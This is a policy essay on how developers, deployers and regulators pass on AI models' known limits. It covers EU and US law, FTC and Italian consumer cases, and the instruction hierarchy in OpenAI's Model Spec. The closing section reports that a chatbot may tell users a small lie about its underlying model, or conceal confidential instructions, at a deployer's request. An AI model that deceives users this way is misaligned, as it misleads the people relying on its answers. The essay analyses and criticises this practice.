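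Suppose the developer knows that its model underrates work experience when it reads a CV in Polish, and an applicant with a Polish CV has just missed the shortlist. The information would have to pass through four steps to reach the applicant.

The first is from the developer to the bank's software team. Annex XII has no entry for the problem, and according to Punzi and colleagues, it requires strictly less than the file that developers keep for regulators. The bank could ask a signatory of the Code about Polish and expect an answer within 14 days, but someone would have to think of asking. From December 2027, the written agreement could require the developer to report such problems without a request. But the developer knows more than the bank and has more bargaining power, so it will largely decide what the agreement contains. The AI Office may publish model terms for these agreements, which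 would help the weaker side, but it had not done so when Punzi and colleagues were writing. Buyers can borrow from the model clauses that a group of public purchasers drafted with the Commission's support.

An intermediary can make this first step harder. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) notes that a company that gets a model through a cloud host has a contract with the host but possibly none with the developer. Similarly, if a bank builds on a system such as Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models, its supplier is Microsoft, and Microsoft may not have full information about the model. A written agreement with such a supplier can only cover what the supplier knows.

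If the bank does learn about the Polish CVs, the second step should work well. Its software team would have to list the problem in the instructions as a known circumstance that reduces accuracy. The human resources department, which is the deployer in the EU sense, would read there that it should check these applications by hand.

At the third step, from the recruiter to the applicant, the law no longer requires anyone to pass on information about the system's limits. Article 26 requires the department to tell applicants that a high-risk AI system is involved in decisions about them, but not to repeat anything from the instructions. Even a recruiter who knows about the problem with Polish CVs can comply with a single sentence saying that AI is used. An applicant who could have sent a CV in English then has no reason to do so.

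The last step is the explanation. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by such a decision can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The department might truthfully answer that the system gave a low score for relevant experience and that a recruiter confirmed it. The applicant would conclude that they needed more experience. The answer would not reveal that the model had misjudged their experience, because the article covers the reasons for the decision and not the system's known weaknesses. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organization that campaigned for this right, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. An explanation that omits the system's relevant limits would often not enable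 them to do so.

It is also doubtful whether an applicant can use Article 86 yet. Lawmakers did not postpone it, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a court could decide either way. Few applicants may raise the question before December 2027, because employers don't yet have to give the notice under Article 26, and an applicant who doesn't know about the system is unlikely to ask for an explanation of it.

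### Four American approaches

The United States has no general law that requires information to be passed along the chain in this way. Its rules cover particular decisions, types of content, professions and buyers.

In May 2026, Colorado passed Senate Bill 26-189, which regulates automated decisions about people and replaced an earlier AI law before the state had enforced it. PPC Land (2026) reports that the new act contains disclosure duties and consumer rights and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. In April, however, a federal court hearing xAI's lawsuit against the earlier law ordered the attorney general not to enforce that law or any legislation amending it until the state had finished making rules and the court had ruled on the case. In a policy statement proposed in July, the Federal Trade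 Commission also argued that Colorado's rules on discrimination could push developers to distort accurate answers, and that federal law would then override those rules. No court has ruled on that argument. Companies therefore can't be sure that the act will be enforceable when it takes effect.

California's AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942) applies to developers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users, and it covers images, video and audio but not text. These developers must embed a hidden disclosure in the content that includes the developer's name and the system's name and version. A developer that licenses its system to another company must require by contract that the licensee keep the system's ability to add this disclosure, and must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. A later bill moved the law's start date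 from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

This gives the flow-down clause the force of law. A developer can overlook a breach of its own terms, but the California act requires it to respond once it knows of a violation. The information covered is narrow, since it identifies the system without describing its limits, and the developer has to respond only to violations it discovers. But lawmakers could use the same mechanism to enforce a duty to display the developer's list of known failures.

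The federal health department's HTI-1 rule of 2024 applies to certified health-record software. If the software company supplies a predictive tool, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, it must let users see 31 facts about the tool in plain language. These include the intended patients, uses to avoid, known limitations, and test results. If a hospital installs another company's tool, the software must have a place for these facts, but the software company doesn't have to supply them.

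The disclosure HTI-1 requires is close to the original idea of a model card, but its reader is a doctor or nurse about to act on the result. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement as part of a broad reduction in its certification rules. If it does, clinicians will again depend on what each vendor chooses to show them. Patients would lose less, because the rule never gave them access to this information.

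The fourth approach uses the government's power as a customer. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued Memo M-26-04, which covers language models that federal agencies buy, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. An agency must obtain the acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, materials that help its staff use the product, and a way for them to report bad answers. The memo is mainly meant to ensure that models are truthful and ideologically neutral, so information about limits is largely a by-product. Still, agencies get most of the documents they would need to compare a vendor's promises with the developer's warnings. The memo doesn't call for that comparison, and someone who receives an AI-drafted letter from an agency won't see the documents.

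### Small firms and trade secrets

Every such rule costs money to follow, and a small company has fewer people to do the work. Perault makes this argument in *AI Model Facts*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI startups. Because a law may punish incomplete or inaccurate disclosures, companies need lawyers to check them. Large developers already employ lawyers, but a startup has to take money and time away from its product. Different rules in 50 states would multiply the work. Disclosure rules could therefore protect large companies from competition.

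Perault also sees a constitutional problem. US courts generally let the government require commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. In two recent cases, a federal appeals court ruled against California laws that made online companies assess risks to children or report on their content moderation. Perault expects laws requiring AI developers to predict speculative harms to fail for the same reason. He instead proposes a short fact sheet from the developer of each base model, with its release date, training data cutoff date, supported languages, the company's location, links to its terms, and scores on standard tests.

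EU lawmakers have partly accepted the argument about cost. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes how they extended simplified documentation, lighter quality-management rules and lower penalties to companies somewhat too large to count as small businesses. These changes make the rules cheaper to follow, but the duty to inform remains.

The objection is weaker when the small firm is the one that needs the information. Punzi and colleagues emphasize that the company building the final product is legally responsible for it but can't match the developer's data, computing power or means of testing. If a thousand startups build on one model, each must discover the same failure itself or sell a product that contains it. One list of known failures from the developer would save most of that work. A disclosure rule for base models therefore burdens a few companies, most of them large,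 and benefits many startups.

Perault's fact sheet also applies only to base models, so he and his critics may disagree more about what should be disclosed than about who should disclose it. The sheet has no entry for known failures. An entry listing only failures the developer found in its own tests would be as factual as a test score, without requiring speculation. A developer might object that it would be penalized for testing thoroughly, since a company that never looks for failures would have none to report. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage of not testing by also requiring developers to state what they had not tested.

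Trade secrets are a different problem. Schnurr warns that suppliers may stop offering their products for high-risk uses if the duty to share information seems excessive or unclear, and that the loss would be greatest in fields such as medicine, where AI can do a lot of good. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, but its argument doesn't depend on who paid for it. The exception in Article 25 already gives suppliers of AI systems a legal way to withdraw.

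Still, users seldom need the information that competitors want. A developer can reasonably keep its weights, training data and methods secret. But any customer could discover by testing that its model misreads Polish CVs, and a competitor could use that fact for little besides advertising. Schnurr's concern is more persuasive for distant suppliers. An AI agent may use a search engine or another online service whose provider doesn't know that it has become part of a high-risk system. Requiring a written agreement from every such provider would be impractical. The duty to report failures is much easier to justify for the company that trained the model, because it is the most likely to know about them.

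### Claims that agree with the documentation

None of these laws fully requires a deployer's claims about its product to agree with the developer's documentation of the model. Article 53 gives Quillwort access to the documentation but doesn't regulate what Quillwort puts on its store page. Article 50 regulates a notice that contains nothing to compare with the documentation. California's act requires a picture to carry the name of the system, but not a statement of what the system does badly. General bans on deceptive claims apply to the store page, but they don't make the developer's documentation the standard for judging it.

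The EU's high-risk rules come closest. The instructions for use must be "complete, correct and clear", and a system's intended purpose depends partly on its advertising. From December 2027, a recruitment company that advertised its system for CVs in any language, while its instructions warned against using it for Polish ones, would be contradicting itself in documents that the same authority can read. But the authority would be comparing two documents from the same company, and if the model's developer had never reported the problem, they could agree and both be wrong. The rules also wouldn't cover most consumer chatbots. Quillwort's app might become a high-risk system if regulators treated it as a medical device, and the rules would then apply to it from August 2028.

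A short law could close this gap. It might prohibit a company from claiming more for a product than the model's documentation supports, unless the company has tested the finished product and can show the results. The exception is necessary because retrieval or further training can make a product better than the model it is built on. For anyone outside the two companies to check a claim, the developer would have to publish the model's known limits instead of sharing them in confidence, and the deployer would have to name the model and version. For Quillwort, the main advantage over a contract is that the law would also bind its rivals, including any that had chosen a developer with more lenient terms.

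## When does a product's claim or silence break consumer law?

General consumer law already covers Quillwort's store page, which compares the app with a doctor, names a model that answers few of the questions and doesn't mention errors. Regulators in the United States and Italy have brought cases against AI companies on similar grounds. Most of the American cases concern companies that published a number or a promise they couldn't support. Companies that say nothing about their model's faults are at less risk, although the Italian authority has begun to treat that silence as a problem.

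### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the FTC's test for deception, which dates from 1983. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC need not find anyone who was misled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes, and the company's motives don't matter.

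An advertiser must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it, so a company can break the law with a claim that later turns out to be true. How much evidence the company needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would consider enough. A company that claims "tests show" something must have those tests. Vague praise, such as "the friendliest health app", needs no evidence. "As reliable as your own doctor" is closer to an objective claim, because someone could test it by comparing the app's answers with those of doctors.

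A company's silence can be deceptive or unfair. In 1984 the FTC decided a case against International Harvester, which had sold tractors whose fuel tanks could spray hot gasoline when a farmer loosened the cap. The company had known of the danger for years without adequately warning its customers. The FTC explained that a half-truth is deceptive because what the company does say creates a false impression. Offering a product for sale can also create one, by implying that the product is fit for its normal use. But a company that fails to mention something, without creating a false impression about it, has not deceived anyone. The FTC therefore found International Harvester's silence unfair rather than deceptive.

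Unfairness is harder to prove. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A user who doesn't know that Quillwort makes up drug interactions can't easily guard against them. The company would reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, and that a careful user would ask a pharmacist.

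### Workado and the students' detector

The case closest to Quillwort's situation involves Workado, an Arizona company that sold a program for guessing whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Workado advertised this AI Content Detector as 98.3% accurate and charged $49 a month for unlimited use. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had not built, trained or tested the detector's model. The model came from Hugging Face, where students in Norway had posted it after writing an undergraduate thesis on detecting AI-written academic text.

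The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado promoted it mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, and said it also recognized text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text. They had also published much worse results for other kinds of text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

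Many accounts of the case confuse these last two figures. The FTC's own first press release gave 53% as the detector's accuracy and credited it to "independent testing". If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the model must have classified about 95.8% of the human texts correctly, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. It would then have wrongly labelled about 4% of the human texts as AI-written, while a coin toss would have mislabelled half of them. The FTC's comparison of the detector to a coin toss is therefore fair only for AI-written text.

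Even so, the detector could do harm. Suppose a teacher checks 100 essays, ten of which are AI-written. At those rates, the detector would flag about five of the ten and about four of the 90 that students wrote themselves. Nearly half of the accused students would be innocent, and the teacher would have had no reason to suspect this from the claim "98.3% accurate".

A deployer can rely on a developer's figures only as far as the developer's test matches the product and its use. Workado's product was used on a different kind of text, produced by different AI programs, from the text in the developer's test, and Workado did no tests of its own to account for either difference. Quillwort would have a similar problem if it advertised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench score, because the score measures neither the finished app nor the model that answers most of the app's questions. Quillwort could probably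 quote the score as OpenAI's result for Astra if it clearly stated that the app works differently, but the score would then do little to promote the app.

The students described the detector more honestly than Workado advertised it, but their documentation was easy to misread. A Hugging Face card for a related model from the same project lists this detector's accuracy as 98.2% in a table labeled "in-domain", meaning the kind of text it was trained to judge. The card links to another site for fuller results. A marketing employee could easily copy the number and miss the label. That mistake would not have excused Workado, because intent is irrelevant and the company had to have evidence for what it told customers. The published results also made it easier for the FTC to show that the claim was unsupported, since it could use the developers' own data.

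According to the FTC, its final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The company must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file yearly compliance reports for four years. The order lists no payment. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* adds that Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing and needs adequate, timely evidence each time it repeats a claim. An old test would therefore become weaker evidence as new AI models appeared.

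### Robot lawyers, sales agents and hospital notes

Other AI companies made bolder promises with less evidence. DoNotPay, for example, sold what it called the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its answers were as good as a human lawyer's and had employed no lawyers to check them. A January 2025 order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and it bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence.

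The FTC's case against Air AI, which sold conversational AI and related business opportunities to entrepreneurs and small firms, mainly concerned money. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes allegations that the company misled buyers about their likely income, its refund guarantees and the performance of what it sold. The settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but DiResta doesn't say how much the company has paid. Such judgments can greatly exceed the sums collected. In a similar case against FBA Machine, the FTC suspended part of a $15.7 million judgment because the defendants couldn't pay.

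| Company | What it advertised | What the authority alleged | Payment or judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | A 98.3% accurate AI detector | Evidence covered only academic text | None listed |
| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" | No test against human lawyers | $193,000 paid |
| Air AI | Income and business growth from AI | Unsupported claims and misleading refund guarantees | $18 million judgment |
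| Sellers of "Active Listening" | AI that targets ads using overheard conversations | No voice data, only resold email lists | $930,000 in total under proposed orders |
| Pieces Technologies | Severe hallucinations in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries | Figure was probably inaccurate | None |

The small sums partly reflect limits on the FTC's powers. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's practice of using one section of its founding law to recover consumers' money directly in court. The agency can more easily obtain money from companies that have broken specific rules, such as the telemarketing and business opportunity rules it accused Air AI of breaking. For a company that has only exaggerated its product's accuracy, the main threat is the FTC's order, because violating it can lead to civil penalties.

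Texas's case against Pieces Technologies came closest to addressing a model's known limits. Pieces, a Dallas company, sold software that summarized patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and might have misled hospitals, and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

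A rate that low is very difficult to establish. Suppose reviewers check n summaries and find no severe error. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the chance of that result would be (1 − 1/100,000)^n, which falls below 5% only when n reaches about 300,000. At ten minutes per summary, the reviewers would need 50,000 hours. A company could reach the figure with less work by defining "severe" narrowly, but a hospital could not tell from the advertisement that it had done so.

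The settlement addresses both difficulties. For five years, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor support it. It must also give customers documentation of the product's known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients. None of the FTC orders in the table is known to impose a duty this broad. However, the information goes only to the hospitals, not to the patients described in the summaries.

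### When does a developer answer for a deployer's claims?

Workado's students did nothing to promote the false claim. A developer that knows how its customers use its model may face more legal risk. Under a theory called "means and instrumentalities", the FTC can pursue a company that gives others the means to mislead the public, even if the company never deals with the public itself.

In September 2024, the FTC alleged that Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could generate customer reviews, had given its customers the means to deceive shoppers. It also alleged that the service was unfair because it could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy. Some customers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to stop offering a service for writing reviews, and the FTC approved the settlement that December over the dissents of Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and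 Melissa Holyoak.

Ferguson later became chairman. In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to reconsider orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025, the agency withdrew the Rytr settlement with the company's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the original complaint did not describe a violation. It recognizes at least three situations in which a supplier may be responsible, each with an equivalent in the AI supply chain.

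A supplier may be responsible for a customer's deception if it supplied the deceptive marketing material. If OpenAI gave deployers a banner saying its model was as reliable as a doctor, it could be responsible when Quillwort displayed it. The same might be true of an inflated benchmark score if OpenAI encouraged deployers to advertise it. A supplier may also be responsible if its product is inherently deceptive, but a general-purpose model is not, because it has many honest uses. Finally, a supplier may be responsible if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to break Section 5.

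Only the last is likely to matter to most developers. The FTC decided that Rytr's records were not enough, because the complaint did not allege that anyone had published the reviews, or that Rytr knew or should have known that customers were using them to deceive anyone. Similarly, a developer learns little about an app's advertising from logs that show thousands of medical questions. The system prompt naming the model Dr Quill would be better evidence, and a letter from a campaign group with the store page attached would be stronger than either.

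The knowledge requirement could discourage developers from looking for misleading claims. If OpenAI registered each product and checked its advertising, it might have to act on what it found. The words "reason to know" reduce the advantage of not looking, since a company can't always protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. It is unclear how obvious the signs must be when a developer has thousands of customers and automated systems scan most of the traffic.

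In the dissent quoted in the withdrawal order, Ferguson argued that the case against Rytr would equally condemn makers of pencils, typewriters and billboards. The comparison works well for a general-purpose model but less well for a tool with a dedicated function for writing reviews, whose provider, unlike a pencil maker, receives a copy of everything its customers write. The FTC still accepts the theory in principle, and the withdrawal was the agency's decision rather than a court's, so a later commission could apply the theory more broadly.

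### Italy's cases about missing warnings

EU consumer law deals with silence more directly. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which Italy has written into its Consumer Code, a trader commits a misleading omission by leaving out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. The omission must be likely to lead the consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts. An omission can be misleading even if it doesn't turn something the trader said into a half-truth.

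The Italian Competition Authority used this law to investigate three AI companies over hallucinations. They were DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that offers its own chatbot, Mistral, a French developer, and ScaleUp, a Turkish company. ScaleUp doesn't train the models behind its app, NOVA AI, which gives users access to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The law firm BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* describes what the authority found on the DeepSeek and NOVA AI screens when it opened those two cases in 2025.

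| Product and place | Before | Promised change |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, chat window | "AI-generated, for reference only", in English | A permanent notice in Italian to verify answers, which may be inaccurate |
| DeepSeek, registration page | No warning | A banner with a warning |
| DeepSeek, legal, medical and financial questions | No specific warning | An extra banner in Italian within the conversation |
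| DeepSeek, terms of use | English only | An Italian translation |
| NOVA AI, chat window | No warning | A permanent notice in Italian about hallucinations |
| NOVA AI, description of the service | Inconsistent lists of the chatbots available | A statement that it is one interface to several chatbots, with a description of each |

DeepSeek's new notice reads, in part, "Always verify the accuracy of the responses, which may contain inaccuracies". GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, reports that the authority accepted the company's commitments on December 16, 2025 and gave it 90 days to implement them. DeepSeek had argued that no developer could eliminate hallucinations and that it was meeting its duties by improving its models. But if hallucinations can't be eliminated, customers have more reason to know about them. The authority welcomed DeepSeek's promise of further technical work but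 still wanted a visible warning.

The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced on April 30, 2026 that all three companies had agreed to show permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and to give people clearer information before they buy or register. Mistral's inclusion suggests that the authority wasn't concerned only with products that lacked an Italian office or a well-known brand.

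The NOVA AI case is the most useful of the three for Quillwort, because NOVA AI also sells access to other companies' models. When the authority opened the case, it observed that users might infer the risk of hallucinations from the underlying services' warnings about inaccuracies. It didn't explain what followed from this, but OpenAI's warning in ChatGPT evidently wasn't enough to stop the authority from investigating a company that put the same technology in another app. That seems right, since someone who uses NOVA AI may never have opened ChatGPT.

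The authority also regarded the identity of the underlying chatbots as essential information. NOVA AI sometimes mentioned only ChatGPT and Gemini, and sometimes also Claude and DeepSeek. It didn't specify which versions came with a paid subscription, so customers couldn't judge whether they would get anything better than the free version or the original chatbots. The company has promised to make clear that it neither combines nor processes the chatbots' answers. The authority didn't specify in its announcement whether the new descriptions must include version numbers, which users would still need to find the right model card.

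ScaleUp could not avoid the law by offering a free version, because choosing NOVA AI over a competitor, or over the original chatbots, is a "transactional decision" even if the user pays nothing. The authority was also concerned that people who trust an invented answer may make bad decisions about their health, money or legal rights. BDK Advokati points out that the AI Act would not have required DeepSeek or ScaleUp to warn users about hallucinations.

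All three cases ended with commitments and no finding of infringement, so the authority never had to prove that the silence was unlawful, and the companies never had to defend it in court. GALA notes that the DeepSeek decision doesn't bind other companies, though it shows what the authority considers adequate. Italy's communications regulator declined to give an opinion on DeepSeek because it thought that the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces, might apply. The competition authority disagreed that DeepSeek was a service covered by the act, and said that it would keep its own powers over unfair practices even if it were.

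### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

The FTC has taken nearly the opposite view of hallucinations. In July 2026 it voted 2-0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI companies that steer their systems away from accuracy. President Trump had asked for such a statement in a December 2025 executive order. The FTC (2026) is mainly concerned with undisclosed ideological aims and with state laws, such as Colorado's, that it thinks encourage them, but its reasoning extends to any hidden objective.

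The argument is that AI companies implicitly promise customers that their systems aim for the best answer that technology and resources allow. A company may therefore be deceiving users if it deliberately makes its system pursue another goal that they wouldn't expect. Inside Privacy (2026), the law firm Covington's blog, notes that this theory differs from the agency's earlier AI cases, which largely concerned false claims about what a product could do.

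Hallucinations, by contrast, do not "in and of themselves" violate Section 5, because the FTC attributes them to the limits of the technology. A company could still break the law by misrepresenting how likely they are. Accuracy claims like Workado's would therefore remain risky, while saying nothing about errors would be less risky. Consumer Finance Monitor contrasts this with a 2023 warning from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal agency, that a bank may break the law if its chatbot gives inaccurate information where the law requires accuracy.

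It is not always clear whether a model's false answer comes from a technical limit or a developer's choice. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) points out that developers decide when a model should guess and when it should admit uncertainty. A model that guesses more often answers more questions but also invents more facts. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with 20 other attorneys general, warned that hallucinations may come to depend on design choices as the technology improves. Excusing all hallucinations now could protect a company that later had a cheap way to reduce them and didn't use it.

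Deployers make such choices too. Quillwort tells its model to sound confident, presumably because users like confident answers. If this makes the model guess instead of recommending a pharmacist, Quillwort is at least partly responsible for the resulting errors. Under the proposal, the FTC could argue that Quillwort had put persuasion ahead of accuracy without telling anyone. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help, because the proposal requires a disclosure prominent enough to change what users expect, and a more surprising hidden objective requires a more prominent disclosure.

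Critics object to the implied promise for different reasons. ZwillGen argues that a model has no neutral version for a company to depart from, because training consists of choices about how the model should answer. It prefers the existing rule, which depends on what a company claimed and whether it had the evidence. In comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) supports the exception for hallucinations and action against specific, testable claims, but thinks the implied promise departs from the FTC's own deception policy. The International Center for Law & Economics reviewed what the major AI companies tell the public and doubts that the agency would have a workable basis for enforcement. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) raise free-speech objections and question the agency's authority.

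The objection about neutral models is persuasive for questions with no single right answer, such as who the most influential Americans were, but less so for questions like the correct dose of a medicine. An instruction to recommend a sponsor's pills would mislead users whether or not the model was neutral beforehand. The FTC could probably act against that conduct under its existing policy on omissions, so the new statement may add little for products like Quillwort.

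At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal, and the FTC does not seem to have issued a final version since. Even a final statement would not have the force of law, but it would show which cases the agency intended to bring.

The FTC has also begun to examine developers directly. CBS News reported that in October 2026 the agency confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, and that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency has not accused either company of deception, but its inquiries could show whether it is willing to treat what a developer publishes about its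 safeguards as a claim to consumers, and to compare that claim with the company's internal records.

### What a regulator could prove against Quillwort

"Powered by GPT-6 Astra" would probably be the easiest of Quillwort's claims to disprove, because the company's bills and server logs would show which model answered. A regulator would also have to show that the model's name influenced customers, which it probably did if Quillwort put it on the store page to attract them. The FTC could challenge "as reliable as your own doctor" without measuring the app's reliability, by asking for the study that supported the comparison. Quillwort has none. European authorities can also require a trader to provide evidence for its factual claims.

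The conflict over prohibited uses is harder to fit into consumer law. Breaking OpenAI's rule on tailored medical advice is a breach of contract, but users who have never heard of the rule haven't been falsely promised that Quillwort follows it. The title "Dr" could itself be deceptive if it makes people think a doctor checks the answers.

Now suppose OpenAI's documentation warned that the model often gave wrong doses for children, and Quillwort read the warning but told nobody. While the store page still compared the app with a doctor, the FTC could call the silence a half-truth. If Quillwort deleted the comparison, the FTC would have to argue that selling a health app implies it is safe to ask about children's doses, or prove that the silence was unfair. OpenAI's warning would be valuable evidence in either case if the regulator could see it, but some of the information that developers give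 deployers under the EU's rules is confidential.

Italian law would offer a more direct route, since a parent clearly needs to know about the problem before relying on the app. But the authority has so far accepted general warnings that answers may be inaccurate, and no case has tested whether a company must disclose a particular known fault. Quillwort has a 2% rate of serious errors and its rival has a 5% rate, but both could display DeepSeek's new notice word for word, so parents comparing the apps would see the same warning on each.

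## Can the model itself keep users correctly informed?

The model can address the question a user has just asked, while a notice under the chat window has to suit every question. If a parent asks Dr Quill about a child's dose, the model could reply that it often gets such doses wrong and that a pharmacist should check. A developer could train a model to do this in every product built on it, without reading any store pages. But the deployer also gives the model instructions that the user can't see.

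### How a model ranks its instructions

Instructions from different sources can conflict. For example, OpenAI might train the model not to lie, Quillwort might tell it to sound confident, and a user might tell it to ignore Quillwort. Each message has a label showing its source, and a developer can train the model to rank instructions by these labels, for instance by rewarding answers that follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles called a constitution. Fortune (2026) describes how Claude uses these principles to critique and revise its own answers during training, so the method doesn't rely only on human feedback.

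OpenAI (2025) sets out its ranking in the *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave. As in its policies, OpenAI calls the deployer the "developer". It reserves "system message" for its own instructions, so what most of the industry calls a deployer's system prompt is a "developer message" in the Spec. The table lists the levels in the October 2025 version from highest to lowest and uses "deployer" in its usual sense.

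| Level | Who sets the instruction | Who can override it | Example of a rule OpenAI puts at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec | Nobody | Try to prevent imminent physical harm |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI | Speak only in the preset voice |
| Deployer | The deployer, or OpenAI as a default | OpenAI or the deployer | Add a short disclaimer to medical information |
| User | The user, or OpenAI as a default | Anyone above, or the user, if explicit | Do not lie |
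| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default | Anyone, even by implication | Express uncertainty |

The model is supposed to follow every applicable instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one or a later message at the same level has replaced it. Web pages and files have no authority by default, so a sentence hidden in a web page shouldn't be able to redirect the model.

Deployers can override a protection unless OpenAI puts it at one of the top two levels. The rules against encouraging self-harm and helping with illegal acts are at those levels. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also counts extra safeguards for users under 18 among the hard rules. Honesty is two levels lower, so a deployer can override it with a clear instruction, though not by implication.

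Expressing uncertainty is only a guideline, so Quillwort's order to sound confident is enough to override it. But the rule against lying also covers withholding information that would materially change what the user believes, and "sound confident" doesn't explicitly cancel that rule. A model that followed the Spec closely might drop "I think" from an answer it was fairly sure of, but would still admit when it didn't know a dose. Another model could plausibly fail to distinguish between sounding confident and hiding what it doesn't know.

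OpenAI gives deployers this much freedom partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive. That pressure works only when users notice the rules, as when a recipe app won't discuss sports. A user who never learns that Quillwort told its model to sound confident has no reason to switch apps. OpenAI also argues that requiring users to ask explicitly for a different factual stance keeps the change transparent, but when the deployer gives the instruction instead, only the deployer knows about the change.

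OpenAI promises more for ChatGPT and its other consumer products, where customization should never override anything above the guideline level. This would protect honesty. OpenAI encourages companies using its API to do the same but doesn't require it. It points out that people can always use its own products instead, but Quillwort's users would first have to suspect that they needed to switch.

### What a deployer can tell the model to do

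Both developers let deployers give the model a persona. One of OpenAI's examples is a company bot called Fred, and Anthropic's rules allow Claude to play a different AI. Quillwort could therefore rename its model, but giving it the title "Dr" would still break OpenAI's usage policies.

The Fred example also shows how far a deployer can go in hiding the underlying model. By default, OpenAI's models may tell users which model family they belong to. In the example, the company tells the bot that it is a fine-tuned GPT-4 and should deflect questions about this. When a user asks whether it runs on GPT-4, the bot replies that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. OpenAI marks the reply as correct. The company had no contractual duty to name the model, so it could have had Fred decline to answer. Instead, the bot tells a small lie by claiming not to know something written in its instructions.

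OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly on whether a model may deny being an AI. The Model Spec's rule against pretending to be human is in a section with user-level authority, so a literal reading would let a deployer override it with an explicit instruction, though the deployer might then break OpenAI's ban on deceit or the EU's rule on chatbot notices. The rule from Anthropic's constitution quoted in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* has no such exception. Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI. The word "sincerely" leaves room for fiction, since a user who has asked Claude to play a sea captain and then asks the captain whether he is a man or a ghost isn't trying to find out what Claude is.

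A user also needs to know when the model is withholding something. In another of OpenAI's examples, a deployer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should explain that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometers. Giving only the kilometers would mislead the user by hiding the conflict. If Quillwort barred its model from discussing the side effects of a sponsor's pills, the model should by default tell users that it can't help with that, so they can ask someone else. However, Quillwort could weaken this protection by marking the instruction as confidential.

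OpenAI ranks the possible responses to attempts to extract a secret, from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing the confidential information. The model may lie only to protect instructions that someone has explicitly marked as confidential, and OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare. The ranking suits the secret in OpenAI's example, a ban on the word "delve", but it would be much harder to defend if the secret were that Quillwort had never tested its app on children's doses.

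OpenAI also permits the model some outright deception. It says the model should comply with a deployer's requests "without trying to police the truth", and that a deployer that uses it to mislead people may be breaking the usage policies. This makes protecting users the job of OpenAI's enforcement staff, who may never hear of the app, rather than the model, which is present in every conversation. Anthropic's constitution seems to put its own values first. Lawfare describes them as superseding any other instructions from Anthropic or a user, and they presumably supersede a deployer's instructions too.

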